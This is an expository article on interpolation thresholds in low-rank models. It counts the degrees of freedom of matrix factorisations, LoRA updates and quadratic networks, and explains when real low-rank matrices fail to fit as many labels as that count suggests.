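# Interpolation thresholds in low-rank models: degrees of freedom, sample size and zero training loss

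## Fitting labels exactly with a low-rank model

A low-rank model is a machine-learning model whose weight matrix is the product of two much thinner matrices. Many systems that predict film ratings have this form, as do LoRA adapters, small add-ons that adapt a large language model to a new task. The two thin matrices take far less memory than the full matrix, but a low-rank model can represent fewer functions and so can reproduce fewer datasets exactly. A plausible but possibly wrong estimate of how many data points it can reproduce is its degrees of freedom, the number of independent quantities in the model.

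### Interpolation and its threshold

A training set consists of n samples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, the number that the model f should output for that input. The training loss measures the average mismatch. With the common squared loss it is

(1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²,

which is zero only if every output equals its label. A model that reaches zero loss interpolates the data: its graph passes through every training point and not merely close to them. Interpolation is a fact about the training set alone. A model can interpolate and still predict badly on new samples, and the error on new samples, the test error, is a separate quantity.

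Any model of limited size can interpolate a small enough training set but not a large enough one. The interpolation threshold is the boundary between these two cases, and there are two ways to approach it.

One way to find the interpolation threshold is to fix the model and add samples. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) do this for a small type of neural network in *The Nuclear Route*. With few samples, many different weight settings reach zero loss, but beyond a certain number of samples with noisy labels, none do. The other way is to fix the data and enlarge the model. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, a 2024 study of test error in large models, puts the threshold at the model size where the steadily falling training error reaches zero. Both methods cross the same line in the plane of sample size and model size, and test error often peaks near that line, a pattern called double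 descent.

*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) defines effective model complexity as the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches roughly zero training error on average. That number depends on the optimiser and the data as well as the architecture. A network might have weights that fit every label even though gradient descent, the usual training method, never finds them. Counting arguments concern only whether such weights exist, not whether training reaches them.

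### The linear case

Linear regression is the baseline because the conditions for an exact fit are fully known. With p features x and p weights β, the model outputs β·x. Fitting n labels y exactly means solving Xβ = y, a system of n linear equations in p unknowns, where row i of X holds the features of sample i.

If n ≤ p and the samples are generic, meaning that no row of X is a linear combination of the others, the equations Xβ = y have a solution for every y. If n < p, they have infinitely many solutions, which form a flat space of dimension p − n. If n > p, the vectors Xβ form a subspace of dimension at most p in the n-dimensional space of label vectors, and a label vector drawn from a continuous distribution lies in that subspace with probability zero. For example, a straight line in the plane has two parameters and can pass through any two points with different horizontal positions,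 but a third point generally won't lie on it.

The threshold is therefore n = p. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* calls a model overparameterised when n < p and underparameterised when n > p. In the overparameterised case, more than one β fits the data exactly, and gradient descent started at zero converges to the one with the smallest norm.

Two qualifications in the linear statement will matter later. "Generic" rules out cases such as two samples with identical features and different labels, which no function of the features can fit. "Almost no labels" allows for exceptions. If a linear rule produced the labels without noise, that rule fits them at any n, even with a million samples and two parameters. So p limits how many *arbitrary* labels the model can fit, but not how many it can fit when a rule in the model generated them.

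In the linear case, p is the number of trainable weights, the dimension of the set of functions the model can represent, and the largest number of arbitrary labels it can fit. For low-rank models, these three quantities differ.

### Low-rank matrices as models

The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, which equals its number of linearly independent rows. In a rank-one matrix, every column is a multiple of a single column. A d1×d2 matrix M has rank at most r exactly when it factors as M = UVᵀ, where U is d1×r and V is d2×r. A 1,000×1,000 matrix of rank 10 has a million entries, but its factors U and V have 20,000 in total. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, give this reduction in size as the main reason to run gradient descent directly on the factors, because each step takes little computation and the method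 scales to large matrices.

The linear argument does not carry over directly because the matrices of rank at most r do not form a subspace. For example, the sum of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. These matrices form a curved set, and the set of label vectors they can produce is generally curved too. Different factors can also give the same model, since replacing U by UH and V by V(H⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged for any invertible r×r matrix H. The set of matrices therefore has dimension r(d1+d2−r), which is smaller than the number of trainable entries, r(d1+d2).

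To turn a matrix into a model, something has to connect it to labels. The simplest connection is matrix sensing, in which each label is a weighted sum of the entries of M:

y_i = ⟨A_i, M⟩ = Σ_jk (A_i)_jk M_jk.

The measurement matrices A_i are known and serve as the inputs. For example, the 2×2 matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one. If A_1 is the identity matrix, its label is the sum of M's diagonal entries, 5. If A_2 has a one in every position, its label is the sum of all of M's entries, 9. The problem differs from linear regression with p = d1·d2 features, the entries of A_i, only in the limit on the rank of M.

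Matrix completion is matrix sensing in which each A_i has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each label is one entry of M. The standard example, which Chi and colleagues also use, is film ratings. Rows are users and columns are films. Each user has rated a few films, and the task is to fill in the rest. A rank-r model gives each user and each film r numbers, and predicts a rating as the dot product of the user's numbers and the film's numbers.

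Consider a rank-one model of two users' ratings of two films. Suppose the first user rates the films 4 and 2, and the second user rates the first film 2. The rows of a rank-one matrix are proportional, so the missing rating must be 1. The model can fit almost any three ratings in this way, because a suitable fourth entry makes the rows proportional. (The exceptions arise when the first user's rating of the first film is zero and the other two ratings are not.) It can almost never fit four arbitrary ratings, because no entry is left free. The threshold is therefore three labels, which equals the model's number of degrees of freedom, r(d1+d2−r) = 1·(2+2−1) = 3, although its factors U and V have four entries between them.

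Most research on matrix sensing and completion is about recovery. Chi and colleagues start from a true matrix that produced the measurements and look for conditions under which an algorithm finds it. The sample size at which this becomes possible is the recovery threshold. Interpolation needs no true matrix. The labels can be anything, and the only question is whether some M of the allowed rank satisfies all n equations. Because the equations are the same in both problems, it is easy to misapply a sample size from one to the other.

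### Quadratic networks

Matrix sensing looks remote from neural networks, but one kind of network is an instance of it. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, where unit k computes the dot product of its weight vector w_k with the input x and squares the result, and the output is the sum over units. Stack the weight vectors as the rows of an m×d matrix W. Then:

f(x) = Σ_k (w_k·x)² = ‖Wx‖²

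= xᵀWᵀWx

= ⟨xxᵀ, S⟩, with S = WᵀW.

The label of sample i is a linear measurement of the d×d matrix S, with measurement matrix A_i = x_i x_iᵀ. The network's output is quadratic in its input and in its weights, but linear in S.

The matrix S is symmetric, and because xᵀSx = ‖Wx‖² is never negative, S is positive semidefinite (PSD), meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Its rank is at most m because W has only m rows. Conversely, every PSD matrix of rank at most m equals WᵀW for some m×d matrix W. Training the network is therefore equivalent to searching the PSD matrices of rank at most m, and the network's width m bounds the rank of S. *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (Girardin, Troiani and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this equivalence.

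They, like Erba and colleagues, work with a centred version, which subtracts ‖w_k‖² from each squared term and rescales. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) explain in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* that ‖w_k‖² is subtracted because it is the average of (w_k·x)² over standard Gaussian inputs and carries no information about the particular input. The measurement matrix becomes (x_i x_iᵀ − I)/√d, and the problem is still matrix sensing.

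Increasing the width m beyond d does not let the network represent any more functions, since a d×d matrix cannot have rank above d. A network of width 10d has ten times the weights of a network of width d and represents the same functions. Erba and colleagues prove a stronger result for training with weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights): at every width m ≥ d, the best solutions have the same test error, provided the penalty is matched to the width. At least for this model, counting weights cannot locate the threshold, because the number of weights can grow without limit while the number of labels the network can fit stays the same.

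### LoRA

The low-rank models in widest practical use are LoRA adapters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, proposed them as a cheap way to fine-tune a large pretrained network, that is, to continue training it on a new task. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA leaves the pretrained d×k weight matrix W₀ frozen and trains an update of rank at most r:

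W = W₀ + BA, where B is d×r and A is r×k.

B starts at zero and A at random values, so the adapted network is initially identical to the pretrained one. Training changes only A and B. With rank 4 and adapters on only two kinds of weight matrix in GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The update BA is a rank-r factorisation like UVᵀ, so it has r(d+k−r) degrees of freedom. Fitting it is a matrix-sensing problem if the adapted layer's output passes only through a fixed linear read-out c. For each input x, the network then computes cᵀW₀x + ⟨cxᵀ, BA⟩, which is a known number plus one linear measurement of the update. In a language model, many nonlinear layers lie between the update and the output, and engineers usually adapt many matrices at once, so matrix sensing is an approximation at best.

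### Why random labels are the test

Whether a model can fit a dataset depends on the dataset as well as the model, as the linear case showed. To measure the model alone, researchers choose the labels at random, so that they contain no pattern the model could use.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made fitting random labels the standard test for neural networks. The paper used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random class, and trained ordinary image networks with unchanged settings. An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on the test images, which is about chance. Trained on the true labels without regularisation, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but scored about 86% on the test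 set. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network could fit them perfectly only by memorising them. A perfect fit to the true labels does not show whether the network memorised them or learned a pattern.

The experiment does not locate a threshold, because these networks had far more weights than there were images and were well inside the region where exact fits exist. It also measured accuracy, and predicting the right class is easier than reaching a squared loss of zero. Finding the threshold requires a sweep over sizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports one, with random datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 examples and models of six widths. The largest amount of random data that each model stored grew roughly in proportion to its parameter count. Each maximum is only what training achieved on that grid of sizes, so a better optimiser might have stored more.

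Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, draw a fraction ε of the labels at random and use a fixed rule to generate the rest. The task is pure memorization at ε = 1 and pure rule learning at ε = 0. Real data presumably fall between these extremes, which is one reason to doubt that a threshold for random labels applies directly to a network trained on real labels.

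*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (Steele, 2026) compares the number of samples n with the degrees of freedom of a rank-r update, r(d+k−r). When n > r(d+k−r), there are label assignments that no rank-r update can fit. Steele explicitly notes that a dataset with fewer samples may still be impossible to fit, so the comparison alone doesn't tell us whether the training loss can reach zero. In the two-by-two rating table, by contrast, the threshold was exactly equal to the degrees of freedom.

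## Counting the degrees of freedom of a low-rank factorisation

In the two-by-two rating table, the factors have one more entry than the model has degrees of freedom, because doubling the users' numbers and halving the films' numbers leaves every predicted rating unchanged. A rank-r model has r² such redundant directions.

### Subtracting the factor symmetry

Replacing U and V by UH and V(H⁻¹)ᵀ leaves UVᵀ unchanged. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) call this replacement the gauge action in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*. Before subtracting its dimension from the number of entries in the factors, r(d1+d2), one has to check that no other change to the factors gives the same matrix.

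Suppose that UVᵀ and U′V′ᵀ are the same matrix M, and that M has rank exactly r. The columns of U and the columns of U′ are both bases of M's column space, so U′ = UH for exactly one invertible H. Then UVᵀ = UHV′ᵀ, and because U has independent columns, Vᵀ = HV′ᵀ, which means V′ = V(H⁻¹)ᵀ. The factor pairs that produce M therefore correspond one to one with the invertible r×r matrices. Those matrices have r² entries, and a small enough change to any entry keeps the matrix invertible, so the pairs form a set of dimension r². This holds for every M of rank r, so the set of such matrices has dimension

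D = r(d1+d2) − r² = r(d1+d2−r).

If M has rank below r, many more factor pairs produce it. The zero matrix, for example, comes from U = 0 with any V. This doesn't affect D, because the set of matrices of rank k < r has dimension k(d1+d2−k), which is less than D. The formula for D is standard, and *Rank-Optimal Sample Complexity of Riemannian Gauss-Newton for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2026) starts from it without proof.

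### The rank of the Jacobian

Calculus gives the same number. The Jacobian of the map (U,V) ↦ UVᵀ is the table of partial derivatives of every entry of the product with respect to every entry of the factors. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the factors can move the product. If U changes by δU and V by δV, the product changes, to first order, by

δM = δU Vᵀ + U δVᵀ.

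Choose coordinates in which the columns of U span the first r row positions and the columns of V span the first r column positions. Then δU Vᵀ can be anything in the first r columns and is zero elsewhere, while U δVᵀ can be anything in the first r rows and is zero elsewhere. Together they reach every matrix whose lower-right block, of size (d1−r)×(d2−r), is zero. The rank is therefore

d1d2 − (d1−r)(d2−r) = r(d1+d2−r).

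Vandereycken (2012), in *Low-rank matrix completion by Riemannian optimization*, uses this block form to optimise directly over matrices of fixed rank. The lower-right block stays at zero because a non-zero entry there would raise the rank to r+1.

The two derivations correspond to two ways of describing the set of rank-r matrices, which Luo, Li and Zhang (2021) compare in *On Geometric Connections of Embedded and Quotient Geometries*. One treats the set as a curved surface inside the space of all matrices. The other treats it as a space of factor pairs in which all pairs with the same product count as one point. A smooth one-to-one map connects the two descriptions, so they have the same dimension.

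For d1 = d2 = 100 and r = 5, the full matrix has 10,000 entries, the factors have 1,000, and the model has 975 degrees of freedom. The correction, r², is a fraction r/(d1+d2) of the number of factor entries, which is 2.5% here and usually less in LoRA. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives 130,816 dimensions for a rank-16 update to a 4,096×4,096 matrix, against 131,072 trainable entries. The difference is 0.2%, which hardly matters in practice.

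### The symmetric case

In the quadratic network's matrix S = WᵀW, both factors are the same m×d matrix W, so fewer changes cancel. Replacing W by HW gives WᵀHᵀHW, which for m ≤ d and a W of full rank equals S only if HᵀH = I. In other words H must be orthogonal, a rotation or a reflection. The condition HᵀH = I consists of m(m+1)/2 separate equations on m² entries, so the orthogonal matrices have dimension m² − m(m+1)/2 = m(m−1)/2. Subtracting this from the md entries of W gives

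md − m(m−1)/2.

The rank of the Jacobian gives the same count. A small change δW changes S by δWᵀW + WᵀδW. In coordinates where the rows of W span the first m positions, these changes are exactly the symmetric matrices whose lower-right (d−m)×(d−m) block is zero. Symmetric d×d matrices have d(d+1)/2 free entries and the block has (d−m)(d−m+1)/2, so the difference is again md − m(m−1)/2. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) states the equivalent result, with s = d−m, that the set of symmetric matrices of rank d−s has dimension s(s+1)/2 less than the space of all symmetric matrices.

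S must also be positive semidefinite, but this does not reduce the dimension. The non-zero eigenvalues of S are positive and stay positive under a small change, so every symmetric matrix of rank m close enough to S is also positive semidefinite.

### Saturation

Raising the rank from r−1 to r adds d1+d2 entries to the factors but only d1+d2−2r+1 degrees of freedom. For 100×100 matrices, the first unit of rank adds 199 degrees of freedom and the hundredth adds 1. Beyond r = 100, the formula holds only if r is replaced by the smaller of d1 and d2, and further width adds parameters but no new functions, as in the quadratic network.

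| Rank r or width m, for d = 100 | Entries of U and V | Degrees of freedom of UVᵀ | Entries of W | Degrees of freedom of WᵀW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 199 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 975 | 500 | 490 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 3,600 | 2,000 | 1,810 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 5,000 | 3,775 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,050 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 5,050 |

At r = 50, the set of matrices the model can represent has 2,500 fewer dimensions than the space of all 100×100 matrices, even though the factors have as many entries as the full matrix.

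### Why more labels than degrees of freedom cannot fit

For n fixed inputs, each matrix M gives a vector of n outputs, and the model can interpolate a label vector y only if some allowed M gives exactly y. The claim is that if n > D, these reachable label vectors form a set of measure zero, meaning zero volume in n-dimensional space. A label vector drawn from any distribution with a density is then reachable with probability zero.

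Working with the factors directly would prove this only for n > r(d1+d2). Getting down to D requires a description of the matrices without redundant parameters. Any matrix of rank k has k rows and k columns that cross in an invertible k×k block A. If we reorder the rows and columns to put A in the upper left, with block B to its right and block C below it, the remaining block must equal CA⁻¹B because the rank is k. (In the rating table, the missing rating was 2·2/4 = 1.) The blocks A, B and C have k(d1+d2−k) entries in total, and the rest of the matrix is a smooth function of them. There are finitely many ways to choose the rows and columns, and finitely many ranks k ≤ r, so the model is a finite collection of smooth patches, each with at most D coordinates.

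On each patch, the outputs are a smooth function g of p ≤ D coordinates, with values in n-dimensional space. The remaining step is a covering argument:

1. Cover the patch with countably many closed cubes. On a cube with side s the derivatives of g are bounded, so g stretches distances by at most some factor L.
2. Cut the cube into Nᵖ smaller cubes with side s/N. The image of each one fits in a ball of radius Ls√p/N, whose volume is a constant times 1/Nⁿ.
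3. The Nᵖ balls together have a volume of at most a constant times Nᵖ⁻ⁿ. Since n > p, this goes to zero as N grows, so the image of the cube has zero volume.
4. A countable union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume, which covers the whole patch, and then all the patches.

*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* proves a version of this lemma with the same kind of cubes.

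The proof assumes nothing about the inputs, so the bound holds for any choice of measurements. It needs only the stretching factor L on each cube, so the outputs don't have to be linear in M. This factor also exists for networks with kinks, such as those built from rectified linear units. Continuity alone would not be enough, because some continuous curves pass through every point of a square.

A model that cannot fit its labels exactly may still come arbitrarily close to them. The model sin(θx) has one parameter, so it can fit almost no pair of labels exactly, yet for typical inputs some θ brings it as close as one likes to any n labels between −1 and 1. Matrix sensing is different because its outputs are polynomials in the entries of the factors, and the limit points of a set produced by polynomials have no higher dimension than the set itself. So when n > D, almost every label vector lies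 at a positive distance from the model's possible outputs, and the training loss cannot get below some positive number.

Degrees of freedom can also be used to compare two models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) considers an update that multiplies two rank-r matrices entry by entry and can reach rank r². This update has at most twice the degrees of freedom of one rank-r matrix. For 100×100 matrices and r = 5, that is at most 1,950, while the matrices of rank 25 have 4,375, so the update can represent only a small subset of them.

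If n ≤ D, the proof doesn't imply that a fit exists, and sometimes none does. For example, the uncentred quadratic network ‖Wx‖² cannot fit even one negative label, at any width. If the Jacobian of the n outputs has rank n at some parameter setting, then the model can fit every label vector in a small ball around its outputs there. Showing that it can fit almost every label vector takes a separate argument, which depends on the measurements and on any sign constraints.

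### Other numbers that go by similar names

The raw parameter count is the easiest to obtain and is a valid upper bound on the threshold. It is close to D at low rank but useless at high width, as the last row of the table shows.

The Jacobian rank at one particular solution can be far below D. *Optimistic Estimate Uncovers the Potential of Nonlinear Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls it the model rank. For example, when a 100×100 model with r = 5 represents a rank-one matrix, the Jacobian rank is 199 if four columns of U and the same four columns of V are zero. If those columns of U are zero but all five columns of V are independent, the product can be the same matrix, but the Jacobian rank is 595. It reaches 975 only where both factors have full rank. *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes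 the smallest model rank over all parameter settings that give the same function. It proves that this is the smallest number of samples from which a linearised fit around a perfect solution can single out that function. For a 4×4 matrix with unrestricted factors, the 2023 paper gives 7, 12, 15 and 16 for targets of rank 1 to 4. These values also follow r(d1+d2−r), but here r is the rank of the target rather than of the model. They concern recovery of the target, whereas the model can fit any 16 entries, whatever the target.

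Ferry and colleagues use another measure, the real log canonical threshold λ. In Bayesian learning the expected error on new data falls roughly as λ/n, and an ordinary model with p independent parameters has λ = p/2, so 2λ is comparable to a parameter count. They linearise the network around its pretrained weights and assume that the inputs probe every direction of the update. For a rank-5 update to a 100×100 matrix, their formula gives 2λ = 975 if the true update has rank 5, but 494 if the true update is zero. λ therefore depends on the true update as well as on the model.

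The name most likely to mislead is the statistician's "effective degrees of freedom". If the labels y_i have noise of variance σ² and the fitted values are ŷ_i, it is

df = Σ_i Cov(ŷ_i, y_i)/σ²,

which measures how strongly the fitted values follow the labels. For linear regression with n > p and independent features it equals p, the same as the dimension. For low-rank models it is typically larger.

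Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *On The Degrees of Freedom of Reduced-rank Estimators in Multivariate Regression*, worked this out for reduced-rank regression, which predicts q numbers per sample from p features through a coefficient matrix of rank at most r. If the feature matrix has rank r_x, the dimension is r(r_x+q−r). Their unbiased estimate of df, for r below both r_x and q, is

max(r_x, q)·r + Σ_{k≤r} Σ_{l>r} (d_k² + d_l²)/(d_k² − d_l²),

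where d_1 > d_2 > … are the singular values of the fit without a rank limit, that is, the sizes of its independent components. Every fraction is at least 1, and if all of them were exactly 1 the total would be r(r_x+q−r). So the estimate is never below the dimension. The excess arises because the fit picks its r-dimensional subspace by looking at the labels. Principal component regression, which picks its subspace from the features alone, stays linear in the labels.

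The estimated degrees of freedom can be far above the dimension. Consider fitting a rank-one matrix, which has dimension 3, to all four entries of a noisy 2×2 matrix. If the noisy matrix has singular values 3 and 1, the estimate is 3.25. If they are 3 and 2.9, it is about 31.5, because a small change in the entries can swap which direction the fit keeps. In simulations, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the estimate nearly matched the dimension at the true rank and was well above it at higher ranks, where the fit keeps some components that are mostly noise and drops others.

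The formula relies on Stein's lemma. For Gaussian noise, the lemma replaces the covariance with the average derivative of each fitted value with respect to its own label, provided the fit varies smoothly enough. Yuan (2017), in *Degrees of freedom in low rank matrix estimation*, assumed that the lemma applies. This needed checking because the best rank-K approximation of a matrix jumps where its Kth and (K+1)th singular values are equal. Mazumder and Weng (2019), in *Computing the degrees of freedom of rank-regularized estimators and cousins*, gave a proof by smoothing the estimator with a little Gaussian noise and letting the noise shrink to zero.

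The same idea extends to neural networks, where no formula is available. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, flip a few 0/1 labels at a time, retrain the network, and add up how much each prediction changes with its own label. The result depends on the data and the training procedure as well as the architecture.

Effective degrees of freedom do not help locate an interpolation threshold. A model that interpolates noisy labels has ŷ_i = y_i, so each covariance Cov(ŷ_i, y_i) equals σ² and df equals n. This holds for interpolating models of any size, and we can only know that it applies to a model after finding that the model interpolates.

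## When the count is reached and when it overestimates

A model with D degrees of freedom can fit almost no set of more than D arbitrary labels. Whether it can fit D arbitrary labels, or even D/2, depends on the measurements and on whether the matrix entries must be real.

### Complex matrices reach the count

Suppose first that M may have complex entries and that the n ≤ D measurement matrices A_i are random. Near a matrix of rank r, M can vary in D independent directions. Up to D random linear measurements of a D-dimensional space are independent, so the Jacobian of the n outputs has rank n. The model can therefore fit every label vector in some ball.

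When n ≤ D, the set of outputs that the complex model can reach contains a ball, and this is enough for the model to fit almost every label vector. The outputs are polynomials in the entries of U and V, so by a theorem of Chevalley, finitely many conditions of the form "this polynomial is zero" or "this polynomial is not zero" describe the reachable set. A polynomial that is zero on a ball is zero everywhere, so a set of this form that contains a ball can miss only points where some non-zero polynomial is zero. Those points have measure zero, so the complex model's threshold is exactly D.

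*Algebraic compressed sensing* (Breiding, Gesmundo and colleagues, 2021) also counts the solutions. With exactly D random measurements, the number of complex matrices that fit is the same for almost every label vector. For 2×2 matrices of rank one, that number is 2, because three measurements leave one free parameter in the matrix and setting the determinant to zero gives a quadratic equation in that parameter.

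With real matrices the first step still works, so the model reaches a ball of label vectors whenever n ≤ D. The second step fails because describing the outputs of a real polynomial map may also require inequalities. For example, the map t ↦ t² has one parameter and one output. It reaches every complex number when t is complex, but only the nonnegative numbers when t is real.

### Real matrices can fall short

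The smallest low-rank example is a symmetric 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) and rank at most one. It has two degrees of freedom. If the two labels are the diagonal entries a and c, only b is free, and it must satisfy b² = ac because the determinant is zero. When a and c have the same sign, b can be either square root of ac, but when they have opposite signs, no real b works. Two labels with independent random signs have opposite signs half the time, so half the time the model cannot fit them, even though it has two degrees of freedom. *Typical Ranks in Symmetric Matrix Completion* (Bernstein, Blekherman and Lee, 2019) opens with this example.

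Matrices without the symmetry constraint can fail too. A 2×2 rank-one model has three degrees of freedom and can fit almost any three of the ratings in the earlier table. Now let the three labels be

y₁ = M₁₁ − M₂₂, y₂ = M₁₂ + M₂₁, y₃ = M₁₁ + M₂₂.

The product M₁₁M₂₂ equals (y₃² − y₁²)/4, while M₁₂M₂₁ can be at most y₂²/4, because two real numbers with a given sum have their largest product when they are equal. The determinant can therefore be zero only if y₃² ≤ y₁² + y₂². For independent standard Gaussian labels, this happens about 71% of the time. If the measurement matrices are also random Gaussian, the chance of an exact fit is π/4, or about 79%. This follows from a result by Bergqvist on random tensors. *Typical ranks of random order-three tensors* (Breiding, Eggleston and Rosana, 2024) connects that result to whether a random linear space contains a real rank-one matrix.

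The same connection settles many larger rank-one cases. With D = d1+d2−1 random measurements, the number of complex solutions is the binomial coefficient C(d1+d2−2, d1−1). Non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, so if the number of solutions is odd, at least one is real. For 2×3 matrices there are three solutions, so a real rank-one model can always fit four random measurements. For 3×3 matrices there are six, so they could all be non-real.

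For some matrix sizes the failure starts well below D. If M = xzᵀ, the measurements y₁ and y₂ above are the real and imaginary parts of the product of two complex numbers, x₁+ix₂ and z₁+iz₂. This product is zero only if one of the factors is zero, so only M = 0 fits y₁ = y₂ = 0, and a third label of 1 is then impossible to fit. Multiplying quaternions, which are four-dimensional numbers, similarly gives four measurements of a 4×4 matrix that are all zero on a rank-one matrix only if that matrix is zero. A fifth label can then be impossible to fit, although the model has seven degrees of freedom. The failure persists under small changes to the measurements and labels, so it occurs with positive probability on random data.

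Breiding, Eggleston and Rosana give a heuristic argument that the chance of fitting D random measurements with a rank-one matrix should approach 1 as the matrix's longer side grows, if its shorter side is fixed at four or more. This suggests that the worst real failures occur with small matrices.

### Generic and typical completion ranks

In matrix completion, the outcome depends on which entries we observe. *Typical and Generic Ranks in Matrix Completion* (Bernstein, Blekherman and Sinn, 2018) studies the smallest rank of a full matrix that agrees with the observed entries, when their positions are fixed and their values vary. If complex entries are allowed, almost all values need the same rank, called the generic completion rank of the pattern. If the matrix must be real, different values can need different ranks. A rank is typical if values drawn from a continuous distribution with positive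 density need exactly that rank with positive probability. For a symmetric 2×2 matrix with known diagonal, the generic rank is 1 and the typical ranks are 1 and 2.

Bernstein, Blekherman and Sinn prove two basic facts about these ranks:

- The lowest typical rank equals the generic rank. At the generic rank, real matrices already reach a ball of label vectors, and below it they reach only a set of measure zero.
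- Every rank between the lowest and the highest typical rank is also typical. Suppose that rank r+1 were not typical, so that almost every set of values from a rank-(r+1) matrix also had a completion of rank r. A matrix of rank r+2 is a rank-(r+1) matrix plus a rank-one matrix. We could replace the first part by a matrix of rank r, which leaves a total rank of r+1, and then reduce that to r as well. No higher rank could then be typical.

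They also show that if the generic rank is r, a real matrix of rank at most 2r can match *any* values, including the exceptional ones. Let y be the target label vector, and let y₀ be the centre of a ball of label vectors that real rank-r matrices can fit. For small enough ε > 0, the vector y₀ + εy is also in the ball. If the rank-r matrices M₀ and M₁ fit y₀ and y₀ + εy respectively, then (M₁ − M₀)/ε fits y and has rank at most 2r. The argument requires only that the labels are linear in M, so it covers every matrix-sensing problem. *On Maximum, Typical and Generic Ranks* (Blekherman and Teitler, 2014) proves the corresponding bound for tensors and other kinds of rank.

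The smallest non-symmetric completion pattern known to have two typical ranks is a 4×4 matrix whose diagonal is missing. It has 12 observed entries, and the 4×4 matrices of rank 2 have 2·(4+4−2) = 12 degrees of freedom. Bernstein, Blekherman and Sinn give this example, with p, q, s and t for the missing entries:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | −3/2 | −1 | 1 |
| −5 | q | 1 | −2 |
| −2 | 1 | s | −1 |
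| 1 | −1 | −1 | t |

In a rank-2 matrix every 3×3 determinant is zero. Two of these determinants contain only p and t among the unknowns, and they give

pt − p − 3t + 2.5 = 0 and pt − 2p − 5t + 6 = 0.

Eliminating t leaves p² − 4.5p + 5.5 = 0, whose discriminant is −1.75, so it has no real solution. The discriminant stays negative under small changes to the 12 entries, so 3 is a typical rank, as is 2. Rank 3 is enough for generic values, because the full determinant is linear in each diagonal entry and some real choice of that entry makes it zero.

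Dressler and Krone (2020), in *Multiple Typical Ranks in Matrix Completion*, found that the difficulty disappears in slightly larger matrices. For an n×n matrix with a missing diagonal and n from 5 to 8, the only typical rank is n−2. In the 5×5 case there are 20 observed entries and 21 degrees of freedom at rank 3, so a typical set of values has infinitely many complex completions. It is hard to show directly that one of them is real, so Dressler and Krone also require the first three columns to be linearly dependent, which leaves exactly one completion. The equations have real coefficients, so the complex conjugate of that completion is also a solution. The two must therefore be equal, which means the completion is real.

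In every example Dressler and Krone knew of with more than one typical rank, at least one missing entry could take only finitely many values at the lower rank. Completion over the real numbers may therefore fail only for patterns that use up all the degrees of freedom in some part of the matrix, but they leave this question open. They also knew of no non-symmetric pattern with three or more typical ranks.

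The count can overestimate by much more for symmetric matrices. Suppose we know only the two diagonal blocks, A and B, of a symmetric matrix. Bernstein, Blekherman and Lee prove that if both blocks are invertible, the lowest real rank is the size of the larger block plus a penalty for the mismatch between the signs of the two blocks' eigenvalues. If A has only positive eigenvalues and B only negative ones, every real completion has full rank. Two such 50×50 blocks contain 2,550 labels that no real symmetric matrix of rank 99 can fit, although the symmetric 100×100 matrices of rank 50 have 3,775 degrees of freedom. These labels are an extreme case. If the labels are Gaussian with mean zero, each block has nearly as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and the penalty is usually small.

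### Observation patterns that break the count

For some patterns of observed entries, the count overestimates how many labels a model can fit, even with complex numbers. A rank-one model of a 1,000×1,000 matrix has 1,999 degrees of freedom, but it can almost never fit four arbitrary labels placed where two rows cross two columns, as in the two-by-two rating table. Enlarging the matrix does not help, because the remaining degrees of freedom affect only entries outside this block. Similarly, a model of rank r can almost never fit arbitrary labels on a fully observed (r+1)×(r+1) block. At rank 10, a 1,000×1,000 matrix has 19,900 degrees of freedom, but 121 arbitrary labels are too many if they fill an 11×11 block.

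We can represent a pattern of observed entries as a graph with a point for each row and each column, and a line between row i and column j if we observe entry (i, j). A rank-one model can fit almost all labels on the pattern if and only if this graph has no cycles.

To see why, write M_ij = u_i v_j. If the graph has no cycles, set u_i = 1 for some row i. Each observed entry in that row then fixes the number for its column, v_j = M_ij/u_i, each of those columns fixes further rows, and so on. Without cycles, this process never returns to a row or column that already has a value, so no conflict can arise as long as the labels are non-zero. If the graph has a cycle, the labels along it must satisfy an equation. For a cycle through three rows and three columns, it is

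M₁₁M₂₂M₃₃ = M₁₂M₂₃M₃₁,

since both sides equal u₁u₂u₃v₁v₂v₃. Arbitrary labels violate it. The fully observed 2×2 block is the shortest cycle.

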